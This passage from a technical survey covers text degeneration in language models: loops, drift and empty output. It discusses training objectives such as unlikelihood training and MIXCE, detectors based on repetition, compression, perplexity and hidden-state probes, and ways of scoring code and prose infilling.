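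Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect in a Transformer trained to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower loss were nearly always more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower loss tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. Loss was therefore misleading on strings unlike the training data. A model that has started to loop is also continuing text unlike its training data, although this experiment didn't test that case.

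### Penalising repetition in training

If the loss on human text barely registers bad output, an obvious remedy is to add a term that does. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue 50-word prefixes for 100 words. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They argued that the likelihood objective was a primary cause and added a second term to it:

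−log p(xₜ) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the correct token xₜ. The sum runs over a set of unwanted tokens c, and α sets the sum's weight. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds about 2.3.

They used this term in two ways. At the token level, the unwanted tokens at each position are all the earlier tokens in the training text except the correct next one. At the sequence level, the model generates greedy continuations, and the unwanted tokens are those that belong to a repeated sequence. Because sequence-level training uses the model's own output, it can correct predictions in contexts that human text rarely contains. It took only 1,500 updates, about half of which used the original loss.

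| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Repeated four-word sequences, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The model trained in the ordinary way has almost the same perplexity as the one trained with the sequence-level penalty, but it repeats itself three times as often under greedy decoding and 27 times as often under beam search. The sequence-level penalty also lowered GPT-2's repetition, from 50.6% to 4.2%.

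Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the original in 82% of comparisons when both models used beam search. When the original used top-p sampling instead, they preferred the penalised model in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant, although a small group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

These results show that changing the objective can remove most repetition, but they are weaker evidence about what causes the repetition. A penalty on repeated tokens should reduce repetition whether it comes from the loss, the training text or the network. The equal perplexities do show that the likelihood objective barely favors the less repetitive model, if at all.

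The token-level penalty has a cost, because human text often reuses words. Suppose an earlier word is the right next word half the time, and a new word is right the other half. With α = 1, the average loss is

−0.5 log p − log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the earlier word. The minimum is at p = 1/3, although the true probability is 1/2. Training therefore moves even a perfect model away from the human distribution.

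*Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) reported a larger increase in perplexity from the token-level penalty than Welleck and colleagues had. On Wikipedia text, the penalty raised perplexity from 13.2 to 16.1 and reduced repeated three-word sequences from 42.4% to 29.1%. The paper's own method, ScaleGrad, shrinks the probabilities of tokens not yet used in the text before computing the loss, so the network has to raise them to compensate. It reduced repetition to 14.3%, with a perplexity of 14.2.

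When α is 1 and an unwanted token has a probability above one half, Lin and colleagues' own formula implies that the penalty raises the correct token's score faster than ordinary training does, contrary to their further claim that it can lower that token's probability. For example, if the unwanted token has a probability of 0.8 and the correct one 0.1, the loss falls by 1.3 for each unit increase in the correct token's score, compared with 0.9 in ordinary training. But the update also raises the scores of all the other tokens except the unwanted one, whether or not they would fit. This supports a complaint in *FOCUS & RePAIR* that such penalties discourage repeated tokens without indicating what the model should write instead.

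A more selective penalty can avoid some of the harm. In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, He, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected repetitive answers from Qwen3 models and penalised a passage only at its third occurrence, with all the preceding text as context, so a derivation could still restate an expression without penalty. They added this penalty, and another loss that teaches the model when to stop, to a training method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has access to the reference solution. DITTO, the method that trains on artificial loops, similarly targets text that has already repeated.

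The two added losses raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions by 4.8 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 3.7 points for the 4-billion model and 1.3 points for the 8-billion model. These gains come from both losses combined, but they show that training that includes a repetition penalty can improve accuracy, whereas several of the decoding penalties lowered it.

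### Mixing the two directions

Unlikelihood training requires someone to specify what counts as bad text. In *MIXCE*, Zhang and colleagues tried to discourage all text that people wouldn't write, by adding the reverse direction to the loss:

−η × Σ P(x) log Q(x) − (1 − η) × Σ Q(x) log P(x),

where η sets the balance. The second sum is large when the model often writes texts that are improbable for people. Nobody can compute it for real language, because P is unknown, so they approximated it in three steps.

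1. They replaced log P(x) with P(x), which also rewards the model for writing texts that people write.
2. They rewrote the gradient as an average over human texts, so that the training data could stand in for P. In this form, each text counts in proportion to the model's own probability for it.
3. Because the probability of a whole text is too small for stable computation, they weighted each token by its own probability instead.

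The result is ordinary likelihood training with each token weighted by η + (1 − η)q, where q is the model's probability for that token. With η = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.55, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 0.10. The model therefore learns less from tokens to which it gives low probability, which include noise in the data but also rare words that people chose deliberately.

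Tests on artificial languages with known probabilities show how much less effective the practical approximation is than an exact mixture of the two divergences. In a 20-word language where half of all word pairs were impossible, likelihood training gave the impossible pairs an average probability of 1.4 in 10,000. The exact mixture reduced this to 0.5 in 10,000, but the approximation only to 1.25. The reverse divergence alone gave 0.07 in 10,000, but it fitted the language as a whole about 180 times worse than likelihood training because it gave too little probability to many possible pairs.

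The approximation did better on GPT-2. The table shows results for GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. A higher MAUVE score means samples are closer to human text.

| Training | Perplexity | MAUVE, pure sampling | MAUVE, best top-p setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 18.2 | 0.75 | 0.96 (p = 0.87) |
| Mixed | 23.4 | 0.95 | 0.97 (p = 0.99) |

Perplexity got much worse while samples got much better, as expected if the two losses reward different things. Crowdworkers who compared pure samples preferred the mixed model 135 times and the likelihood model 85 times, with 95 ties. The result was similar for general web text, but the difference was not significant for stories. The best value of η varied between datasets, so tuning the method for training from scratch would take a lot of compute. Greedy decoding still produced loops, which is unsurprising because the mixed loss still uses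 only human-written contexts and gives extra weight to tokens that were already probable.

The reverse term has since become popular in another form. Weighting each token by its probability q is mathematically the same as minimising −q instead of −log q, and *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes −q as a recently popularised loss for fine-tuning. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared −q and related losses with the usual −log q. The alternatives did consistently better on tasks where the model was already strong, −log q did better where it was weak, and neither was reliably ahead in between. This pattern makes sense, since a model's probabilities help to identify noise only if it has already learned the subject. The comparison measured task performance, so it provides little evidence about loops or drift.

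### The case for likelihood

Despite these problems, loss on human text remains a good general guide to a model's abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that abilities follow pretraining loss more closely than the number of parameters. In Meta's OPT family, perplexity was a better predictor than size or training compute of how well models learned 74 tasks from examples in the prompt.

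The relationship has exceptions. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, but some models with similar loss performed differently, and some with lower loss did worse. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes models adapted to Basque, Arabic and Indonesian that had matching perplexity but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests. Loss is therefore more useful for comparing models when their losses are far apart than when they are close, and the infilling results also support this.

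The asymmetry of the loss also has an advantage, because it guards against the error that is harder to repair. A decoding rule can remove bad text that a model would otherwise write, but it can't recover good text to which the model gives almost no probability. In the *MIXCE* experiment, tuning top-p raised the likelihood model's MAUVE score from 0.75 to 0.96, almost equal to the mixed model's. The likelihood model also kept its better perplexity.

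*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that the success of later training and repeated sampling depends on whether good answers have enough probability to turn up among a reasonable number of samples. On one task, next-token training met this condition even though the model's divergence from the data was large, and choosing the best of several samples worked well. If 1% of a model's answers are good, 500 samples will include at least one good answer 99% of the time, but someone still has to recognise it, which is hard when the answers are prose.

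## Detecting bad text in a single sample

Repetition is the easiest failure to detect because a program can count repeated words and phrases without interpreting the text. Drift and emptiness depend on meaning, so detecting them takes another model or a human reader.

### Counting repeated sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Welleck and colleagues measured repetition with the formula

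repetition = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (total number of n-grams).

The looping fill in the infilling experiments contains the phrase "the way is in the heart". Three copies of it without punctuation have 18 words and 17 bigrams (n = 2), but only six distinct bigrams: "the way", "way is", "is in", "in the", "the heart" and, where two copies meet, "heart the". The repetition score is 1 − 6/17, or 0.65. One copy would score 0, two copies 0.45 and ten copies 0.90.

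Long texts inevitably reuse pairs such as "of the", so repetition scores are comparable only between texts of similar length. Counting longer n-grams reduces this problem but can miss repetition with small variations, because changing one word alters up to four overlapping 4-grams. In one greedy continuation from Welleck and colleagues' experiments, "We're going to crash" recurs until the end, giving a 4-gram score of 0.787. Another continuation repeatedly says that a basketball player made the first team, with a new date each time, and scores only 0.277 although it is hardly more informative.

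A simpler measure is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total, which is 5/18 or 0.28 for the three copies above. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of pushing models towards a subject such as carrots. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the average ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with a language model's fluency ratings. But the failed outputs often just repeated the name of the subject, which is the kind of failure that any measure of repetition detects easily. The ratio would miss a string of unrelated words, because few of them would repeat.

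Measures of repetition can wrongly flag correct mathematics, because a derivation has to restate its expressions. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) found that recurring n-grams covered more than 60% of the text even in correct answers. They instead measured the share of the text taken up by the longest block that repeats back to back. For a small reasoning model with its weights stored at 4-bit precision, this share averaged 0.2% in correct answers to school-level problems and 2.4% in incorrect ones. Running out of tokens was a much clearer sign of an incorrect answer, occurring in 6% of correct answers and 49% of incorrect ones.

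### Two rules for loops

Researchers need a yes-or-no rule to count loops, and two recent rules differ considerably. The table shows how much text each rule requires to flag a verbatim loop, assuming overlapping matches are counted.

| | Pipis and colleagues | Chen and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The same 30 tokens occur at least 20 times, anywhere in the text | A span of at least 4 tokens occurs at least 5 times in a row, over at least 60 tokens |
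| Loop of a 6-token sentence | 144 tokens (24 copies) | 60 tokens (10 copies) |
| Loop of a 100-token paragraph | 1,930 tokens | 500 tokens |

Neither rule flags three copies of "the way is in the heart" or a loop that changes its wording. Before its final verbatim loop on the letter-pairing problem, OpenThinker3 1.5B produced variations such as "the word is the two letters in alphabetical order" and "the word is the pair sorted". The model's faulty derivation about numbers divisible by 22 would not have triggered the 20-occurrence rule even with identical wording, because it recurred too few times.

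Both rules also flag good text. If 20 rows of a table end with the same 30-token note, the table counts as a loop under the rule used by Pipis and colleagues. Chen and Wang's rule doesn't flag the table if the other cells differ, because the copies aren't consecutive. But it does flag a grid of zeros, or a 12-token refrain that appears five times in a row. Some of Chen and Wang's prompts required a sentence to appear five or eight times, so a correct answer could count as a loop.

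Pipis and colleagues also tested a looser rule, which counted a response as looping if any sequence of 10 tokens occurred at least 10 times. At temperature 0, this raised the loop rate from 30% to 84% for OpenThinker3 1.5B and from 4% to 49% for its teacher. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were false positives, such as a derivation that kept using the same algebraic expression. Requiring a 30-token sequence to occur 60 times instead of 20 left the rate for OpenThinker3 1.5B almost unchanged, at 27%, but lowered the rate for the distilled Qwen 32B model from 37% to 22%.

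Chen and Wang's counts also depend on the rule used to define a loop. In 1,780 outputs under default settings, they found 233 loops with their usual rule, 309 when they required only three copies and 30 tokens, and 169 when they required ten copies and 150 tokens. Loop rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the rules match.

### Compression

A compression program such as gzip replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so repetition lowers it. If a 50-character sentence appears 20 times, the program stores it once and needs only a few more bytes for the other 950 characters. The ratio might be 0.07, while ordinary prose of that length shrinks only to about half its size.

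Compression is better than n-gram rules at detecting loops whose wording changes slightly, because the program stores only the changed words and refers back for the rest. The basketball text would compress well, for example. But a useful table or a server log would also compress well, and a paraphrased loop would compress less because it repeats fewer exact strings. Very short texts barely compress.

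LoopGuard, the tool by Xu and colleagues that deletes repeated passages from a model's cache, monitors compression and word variety. Its thresholds are a compression ratio of 0.12 and a type-token ratio of 0.2. Repeating "the way is in the heart" would cross the type-token threshold at the fifth copy. The signs must also persist, so a brief repetition doesn't trigger the tool. Xu and colleagues report that these thresholds consistently separated normal text from loops on their own benchmark, but persistent loops are relatively easy to detect.

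### Perplexity that is too low or too high

Loops have very low perplexity, while gibberish has very high perplexity. Suppose a sentence has an average negative log-probability of 3.0 per token, for a perplexity of 20, and each repetition of it averages 0.1. The sentence and nine repetitions together average 0.39, for a perplexity of 1.5. The gibberish continuation of the phone-menu complaint has a perplexity of about 2,000. An evaluator who treats lower perplexity as better will reject the gibberish but prefer the loop to sensible text.

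Macocco and colleagues give five continuations, scored by a separate 13-billion-parameter model.

| Continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.3 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 |
| A sentence about London's finance industry and population | 14.4 |
| A fairy-tale opening about a rabbit | 17.5 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 |

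The loop, the only bad text, has the lowest perplexity, and a well-formed question has the highest. The question scores high partly because it is short, so most of its words have little context to make them predictable. A lower limit high enough to exclude the loop would nearly exclude the plain sentences about vitamin A, and an upper limit would have to be above 50 to keep the question.

Across the 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with the fluency ratings. Low perplexity is commonly reported as evidence of fluency, and this result rules out that practice. Perplexity may still be useful, because a rank correlation measures only a steady rise or fall and can miss a relationship in which text is bad at both very low and very high perplexity.

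Perplexity averaged over a whole text can miss two faults that cancel out. If half of the tokens are in a loop with a perplexity of 2 and the other half are gibberish with a perplexity of 200, the whole text has a perplexity of 20, which looks normal. Scoring short stretches separately would reveal both faults.

### Log-probability as a live alarm

While a model is writing, its own token probabilities are available at almost no extra cost. Ettifouri and colleagues argue against a monitor that tracks the running total of

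D = log p(w) + H,

where p(w) is the probability of the chosen token and H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. Since −H is the average log-probability to expect, D averages zero whenever the program samples from the model's probabilities, whatever the quality of the text. In a loop it is close to zero at every single token. If the loop's next token has a probability of 0.999 and there is one alternative, log p(w) is −0.001, H is 0.008 and D is only 0.007.

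In tests on artificial sequences of probabilities, this monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy sequences and only 42% of the confident loops. The proposed replacement combines a measure of verbatim repetition with a measure of sudden uncertainty, and raises an alarm when the combined score stays high. It caught every artificial loop, as expected of a detector that counts repetition directly.

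On 100 real mathematics problems, the replacement caught 46% to 56% of the failed answers, depending on the model's numerical precision, and falsely flagged about 20% of the good ones. An earlier version, with a poorly chosen baseline, flagged at least 93% of all answers. These outputs contained almost no severe loops, so the test gives no useful error rate for loops.

The argument that token log-probability is "the wrong observable" applies only when the monitor subtracts the log-probability's expected value, which is the negative entropy. This subtraction removes the high confidence that distinguishes a loop. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) averaged the plain log-probability over recent tokens and treated unusually high confidence as a warning. This detector caught between 94% and 100% of loops in three models.

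*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the longest run of tokens with above-average log-probability exceeded 7,000 tokens in incorrect answers, compared with 74 to 545 in correct ones. Some of that difference may reflect longer answers, and each setting had at most 11 correct answers.

De Negri and colleagues gave 3,630 prompts to Apertus, Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sampled ten responses to each prompt. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set. The table gives the range across the three models on test prompts. A probe is a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its predictions.

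| Signal | Loops caught | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| How often the latest n-gram has already occurred | 81–99% | 156–187 tokens after the loop began |
| Share of repeated n-grams in recent text | 93–100% | 148–231 tokens after |
| Average log-probability of recent tokens | 94–100% | 347–945 tokens after |
| Probe on hidden states | 99–100% | Between 172 tokens before and 108 after |

De Negri and colleagues count a loop as starting at the first token of its first copy, which makes the delays look worse than they are. No method that counts repetition can detect a loop before the second copy. Even so, a delay of several hundred tokens means that log-probability is better for stopping a loop than for preventing one.

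At a 5% false-alarm rate, even a detector that caught every loop would raise more false alarms than true ones on Apertus's test responses, because only 3.2% of them looped. A useless detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 97% of the time. Another useless detector, which only checked whether a response had reached the token limit, scored at least 0.998 on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups (1 is perfect).

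### Reading the hidden states

The probes raised an alarm before the loop started for 66% of the loops in Apertus, 59% in Llama and 26% in Mistral. Alarms at random positions would have preceded the loop in 25%, 34% and 17% of the cases they caught, so the probes did better than chance, though only slightly in Mistral. On types of prompt absent from training, the rate of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. Loops in Apertus and Llama also tended to start after the point where healthy responses had ended, so the probes for those two models may partly have learned to recognise long responses.

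Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, had earlier built a detector for reasoning models that also aims to catch repetition with small changes in wording. They split 1,000 reasoning texts per model into paragraphs at the blank lines and compared them using an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They labelled a paragraph useless if its similarity to any of the previous 100 was at least 0.99. These comparisons are too slow to run during generation, so they trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the reasoning model's hidden state at each blank line.

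For a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier labelled 90% to 94% of paragraphs correctly at temperature 0, depending on the benchmark, and 78% to 94% at temperature 0.6. These figures don't separate missed repetition from false alarms. When the program cut off an answer after two flagged paragraphs in a row, accuracy on school-level mathematics at temperature 0.6 fell from 89.8% to 78.2%, so many of the answers it cut off would have turned out right. Asking the model to finish within a small extra budget restored accuracy to 89.7%.

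Some of the classifier's errors may come from its training labels. Xie and colleagues labelled everything after the start of sustained repetition as useless, reasoning that models rarely recover. This is a fair approximation at temperature 0, where 82% to 98% of the Qwen model's paragraphs after that point were repeats. But only 14% were repeats at temperature 0.6 on contest mathematics, the benchmark where the classifier did worst.

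The classifier shows only that the hidden states differ between repetitive and normal text, which is almost inevitable when the context is full of repeats. Xie and colleagues describe the models as self-aware when they are in a loop, but the classifier doesn't show that a model can use this difference to stop.

### Scoring the fit to the prefix

Detectors of repetition and odd wording would not flag GPT-2's sentence about petrels in a news item about whales. To catch drift, an evaluator must compare the continuation with its prefix. Macocco and colleagues embedded both and computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

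| Prompt | Continuation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Narrate a conflict." | Advice on roller skating | 0.04 |
| "Narrate a journey." | Travellers packing up at sunset by a lake | 0.33 |
| "Tell about an innovation." | An account of Gutenberg's printing press | 0.49 |
| "Describe a sound" | A long dictionary-style definition of sound | 0.66 |

Similarity to the prompt separates the skating advice from the rest, but the definition, which is the least informative text, scores highest because it mostly restates the prompt. Refusals such as "I don't have secrets to share", in reply to "Tell a secret", also scored high, and a continuation that copied its prefix word for word would score 1. Similarity can therefore provide some evidence of drift, but it doesn't show whether a text is informative.

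Another approach is to measure how much the prefix helps a model to predict the continuation:

gain = log P(continuation | prefix) − log P(continuation).

In the earlier example of an article on a city's budget, the sentence "The council voted to close two libraries" might have a log-probability of −30 on its own and −20 after the article's opening, a gain of 10 (all figures here are invented). "It is important to look at the situation as a whole" might go from −16 to −15.5, because it is about equally likely in any article. The gain of only 0.5 marks it as generic, even though it isn't off topic. A sentence about whales would probably become less likely after the opening, so its gain would be negative.

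The gain is also unreliable in some cases. Copying the prefix raises it greatly, because a model that has seen the original can predict the copy almost perfectly. A sentence that contradicts the prefix can also have a high gain if it uses the same names and terms. If the model loops on a passage it wrote itself, the later copies are predictable with or without the prefix, so they add almost nothing to the total gain. The average gain per token then falls towards zero, which makes the loop hard to distinguish from empty text.

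Developers can also train a scorer to tell real continuations from deliberately spoiled ones. What it learns depends largely on how the examples were spoiled. If the endings were swapped between documents, the scorer can succeed by detecting a change of subject and never learn to recognise platitudes that stay on topic. A language model's own bad output is closer to the text the scorer is meant to detect, but a scorer trained on one model's output may miss bad text from another.

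### Human readers and model judges

A careful reader can mark where a text goes wrong and why, instead of giving it an overall grade. De Negri and colleagues combined this with a model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which read every response that had reached the token limit, decided whether it had degenerated, and quoted the place where the repetition began. For tables and enumerations, the instructions told the judge to check whether deleting every occurrence except the first would lose information that the task needs.

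Four reviewers then checked 1,024 of the judge's verdicts, one reviewer per response. They agreed with the judge on 1,000 of the 1,017 responses it had labeled degenerate. Most of the 17 verdicts they overturned were for enumerations or searches that were still making progress. The judge was less reliable at locating the start of a loop. Reviewers moved the starting point in 26% of the confirmed Apertus cases, and in ten of the 139 the judge had placed it 380 to 1,250 tokens too late.

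These results show that the judge rarely mistakes good text for a loop. They give little information about how often it misses a loop, because it called only seven of the responses healthy, and reviewers disagreed about one of those. Responses that ended on their own counted as healthy without anyone reading them, even if they contained a loop. The reviewers could also see the judge's verdict and reasons, which may have influenced them.

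Macocco and colleagues provide better evidence on subtler faults. They rated about 1,200 continuations, each up to 100 tokens long, on a scale from 0 to 2, without knowing which model or method produced each one. They then compared their ratings with those of a 32-billion-parameter judge model. On fluency, the ratings were identical in 1,004 of 1,188 cases and at opposite ends of the scale in only 15. But the judge was told to ignore coherence and informativeness when rating fluency, so its fluency scores don't measure drift or emptiness.

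The judge's and the human rater's scores for following the prompt matched in only 817 cases. In 176 cases (15%), the judge gave full marks to a text that the human rater gave a 1. Most of these texts merely elaborated on the prompt. For "Explain a belief", one began "A belief is a deep, personal conviction or opinion" and never explained a particular belief. That may be a defensible answer to a vague prompt, and newer judges may do better. But repetition scores and perplexity also miss this kind of empty text, and embedding similarity rates it highly.

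Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. All the raters in this study scored the same 30 continuations, and their agreement averaged 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But texts of 100 tokens are too short to drift much, and when Hewitt and colleagues tested longer documents, readers often chose GPT-2's ending over the human one.

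## Checking a filled gap

A fluent fill can still fail to lead into the suffix, as "She went to check the tv" does in the story about Patty's dinner, so a check has to cover the text on both sides of the gap. Some checks take almost no effort, while others require running a program or paying a careful reader.

### End markers and copied text

The easiest check is whether the model produced the end marker before reaching the token limit. Bavarian and colleagues treat a missing marker as a sign that the model had trouble connecting the prefix to the suffix, so they prefer samples that have one. If several samples have one, the program can rank them by likelihood or another score. If each fill has a 30% chance of ending properly, one attempt will usually fail, but the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 94% (1 − 0.7⁸).

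The end marker shows only that the model finished the fill, which may still repeat the suffix, as when a model fills "She ate … for lunch" with "leftover pasta for lunch". *From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025) gives a simple rule for removing the repetition. Using only the text already in the editor, a program finds the longest string that both ends the fill and begins the suffix, then deletes it from the fill.

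The rule misses a copy if the fill continues after it, as in "leftover pasta for lunch and". It can also damage a correct fill, because even one shared character counts as a copy. If the prefix ends in "print(", the fill is "sum(x)" and the suffix is ")", the program needs both closing brackets, but the rule deletes one.

### How probable the suffix becomes

A more informative check is to insert the fill and measure how probable the suffix is after it. The chain rule shows how this relates to the probability of the fill itself:

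log P(fill | prefix) + log P(suffix | prefix, fill) = log P(fill | prefix, suffix) + log P(suffix | prefix).

The last term is the same for every fill, so ranking fills by the sum on the left gives the same order as ranking them by their probability given the text on both sides. But like any total log-probability, the sum tends to be higher for shorter texts.

Xu and colleagues use averages per token instead. PILL, their method for diffusion models, picks the one of its five fills with the highest value of

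0.5 × (inner score) + 0.5 × (suffix score).

The inner score is the average log-probability of the fill's tokens, given the prefix and the earlier part of the fill. The suffix score is the average log-probability of four to eight suffix tokens, given everything before them. They are the first few tokens of the suffix and the ones that received the most attention from the gap. Scoring more of the suffix lowered the pass rate, probably because most later tokens depend little on the fill.

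Diffusion models don't normally compute next-token probabilities. PILL therefore adds one mask for each token it scores and lets that mask use only the text before the token. It can score all five fills in a single run of the model.

In this invented example, the prefix is "Mara had forgotten her keys again." and the suffix is "She climbed in and landed on the kitchen floor."

| Fill | Inner score | Suffix score | Combined |
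|---|---|---|---|
| "She called a locksmith and sat down on the step to wait." | −1.5 | −3.4 | −2.45 |
| "Luckily, the window was open." | −2.2 | −2.0 | −2.10 |
| "She climbed in and landed on the kitchen floor." | −2.6 | −0.3 | −1.45 |

The locksmith has the best inner score because it is a predictable result of forgetting one's keys, but that fill gives Mara nothing to climb through. The window does better than the locksmith on the suffix score and the combined score. The copy of the suffix does better still, because a repeated sentence is so easy to predict. A program should therefore check for copied text first and reject this fill outright, since deleting the copy would leave nothing.

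On one-line gaps in Python code, the diffusion model LLaDA passed 51.6% of tests when the program chose among the five fills at random. Choosing by the inner score raised this to 69.0%, by the suffix score to 64.0%, and by both together to 71.4%. The suffix score alone did worse than the predicted length (66.0%), so it is useful mainly as a supplement.

Generating more fills didn't help much either. With nine fills instead of three, at least one was correct in 84.0% of cases, up from 78.3%, but the chosen fill was correct in 70.1%, down from 71.5%.

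### Running the completed program

The usual benchmark for filled code, HumanEval-Infilling, starts from 164 Python problems, each with a reference solution and unit tests. The tests run a function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The benchmark removes part of each solution in three ways.

| Test | Missing part | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single-line | One line | 1,033 |
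| Multi-line | Several lines | 5,815 |
| Random-span | Everything between two random characters | 1,640 |

The multi-line test has about 35 gaps per problem, so it covers far fewer kinds of program than its size suggests.

Bavarian and colleagues found that models with no infilling training solved a fair number of the line tests, because the suffix is sometimes empty or unnecessary. Random spans are a stricter test of whether a fill joins the text around it, since they can begin and end in the middle of a word. On a smaller version of the random-span test, with one gap per problem, a model trained only in normal order scored zero until it was taught to infill.

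Unit tests can detect only the errors their writers thought to look for. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, give the example of a function that hands out ID numbers. According to its documentation, the first ID is 1. The code adds 1 to a counter before returning it, so the counter must start at 0. A 7-billion-parameter model started it at 1, which makes the first ID 2. This fill would pass a test that checked only whether the IDs increase.

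Most gaps in everyday code have no tests of their own. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of fills in several programming languages, instead checks whether the program runs. Each task pairs a correct fill with a plausible wrong one, such as a call to a method that doesn't exist. The benchmark includes a task only if the correct version runs without errors and the wrong one causes the expected type of error. This confirms that invented names are mistakes, but it would not detect the ID counter, which runs normally.

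Erfanian and colleagues then score models on *Delulu* by how often they reproduce the developer's code exactly, apart from spacing. This measure is strict and takes little compute, but it counts every correct alternative as wrong.

### Cutting outputs before scoring

Many benchmarks cut a fill to the number of lines in the removed text before testing it. Otherwise, a model that writes the correct line but fails to stop would get no credit.

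Keeping a fixed number of lines can cut a correct expression in half, so SAFIM, the benchmark in *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024), uses the program's syntax to decide where the fill should end. When the missing part is a block of code, it removes lines from the end of the fill until the rest is a complete block and the surrounding program has its original structure.

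All of these rules give a model credit for stopping when it didn't, and this can change which model looks better. Erfanian and colleagues report every result twice, for the raw fill and for the fill cut to the original number of lines. On one SAFIM task with missing blocks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct matched the original code in 12.4% of raw fills and 30.1% of shortened ones. A version they fine-tuned on fills that end exactly at the edge of the gap scored 26.3% on both, so it did better than the original model on raw fills but worse on shortened ones. The raw score is closer to what a programmer would experience, while the difference between the two scores shows how much of the problem is a failure to stop.

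Cutting the output can also make a good model look worse. Ahmad and colleagues tested a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning it for infilling. The figures are the percentages of completed programs that passed their tests.

| Version and scoring | Single-line | Multi-line | Random-span |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released, raw | 47.1 | 22.4 | 0.9 |
| As released, shortened | 53.3 | 24.3 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned, raw | 91.6 | 67.4 | 34.2 |
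| Fine-tuned, shortened | 88.7 | 61.0 | 43.0 |

In one single-line task, the original line looped over the digits of a number without its minus sign. The fine-tuned model used four lines to remove the minus sign and a fifth to start the loop. Its program worked, but it broke when only the first of these lines was kept.

For random spans, the rule deletes only text that the fill shares with the end of the prefix or the start of the suffix. This helped even the fine-tuned model, which evidently still copied text from around the gap. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using this rule alone for every kind of gap.

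### Scoring prose fills

Unit tests can check code but not prose, so researchers often measure how many words a fill shares with the original passage. In the story about Patty, the missing sentence was "She also had the place looking spotless." The best model tested by Donahue and colleagues wrote "Patty knew her friends wanted pizza", which fits the story but shares no words with the original. "She also had the place looking abandoned" would share six of the original sentence's seven words, although it makes little sense before a dinner party.

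Despite this problem, Xu and colleagues still score prose by word overlap. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) do too in *PreDiff-LM*, but they also use a language model to compare meaning. The human ratings in *PreDiff-LM* cover only text written from scratch, so they give no evidence about its fills.

Donahue and colleagues instead measured how well each model predicted the original sentence. For stories, a model that used the text on both sides of the gap had a perplexity of 15.6, compared with 18.3 for one that used only the text before it. The text after the gap therefore helped with prediction, but this test doesn't assess anything the models wrote.

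In one study, researchers replaced one sentence in a five-sentence story with a model's fill and asked crowdworkers to find it, collecting 100 responses per model. A Stanford AI Lab post also reports a control in which that sentence was the human original.

| Source of the sentence | Readers who failed to pick it |
|---|---|
| BERT, an older model that fills a fixed number of masks | 20% |
| An earlier infilling model | 29% |
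| GPT-2 using only the prefix | 41% |
| GPT-2 trained to infill | 45% |
| Human author | 78% |

Readers found the infilling model's sentence much more often than the 20% expected from random guessing, though far from always. This was impressive for the smallest GPT-2 in 2020. But the model that never used the suffix fooled readers almost as often, and with 100 responses each, the four-point difference could easily be chance. The test therefore mainly measured whether a sentence sounded human, and gave little evidence about whether it led into the rest of the story.

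In later tests, people rate fills directly. In *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing ability, annotators score a model's fill for the missing middle of a text out of 5. They are instructed to ignore any conversation around the fill and, if the model offers several fills, to score only the first. As with cutting code, the score therefore reflects the best part of the output instead of what would appear in the document.

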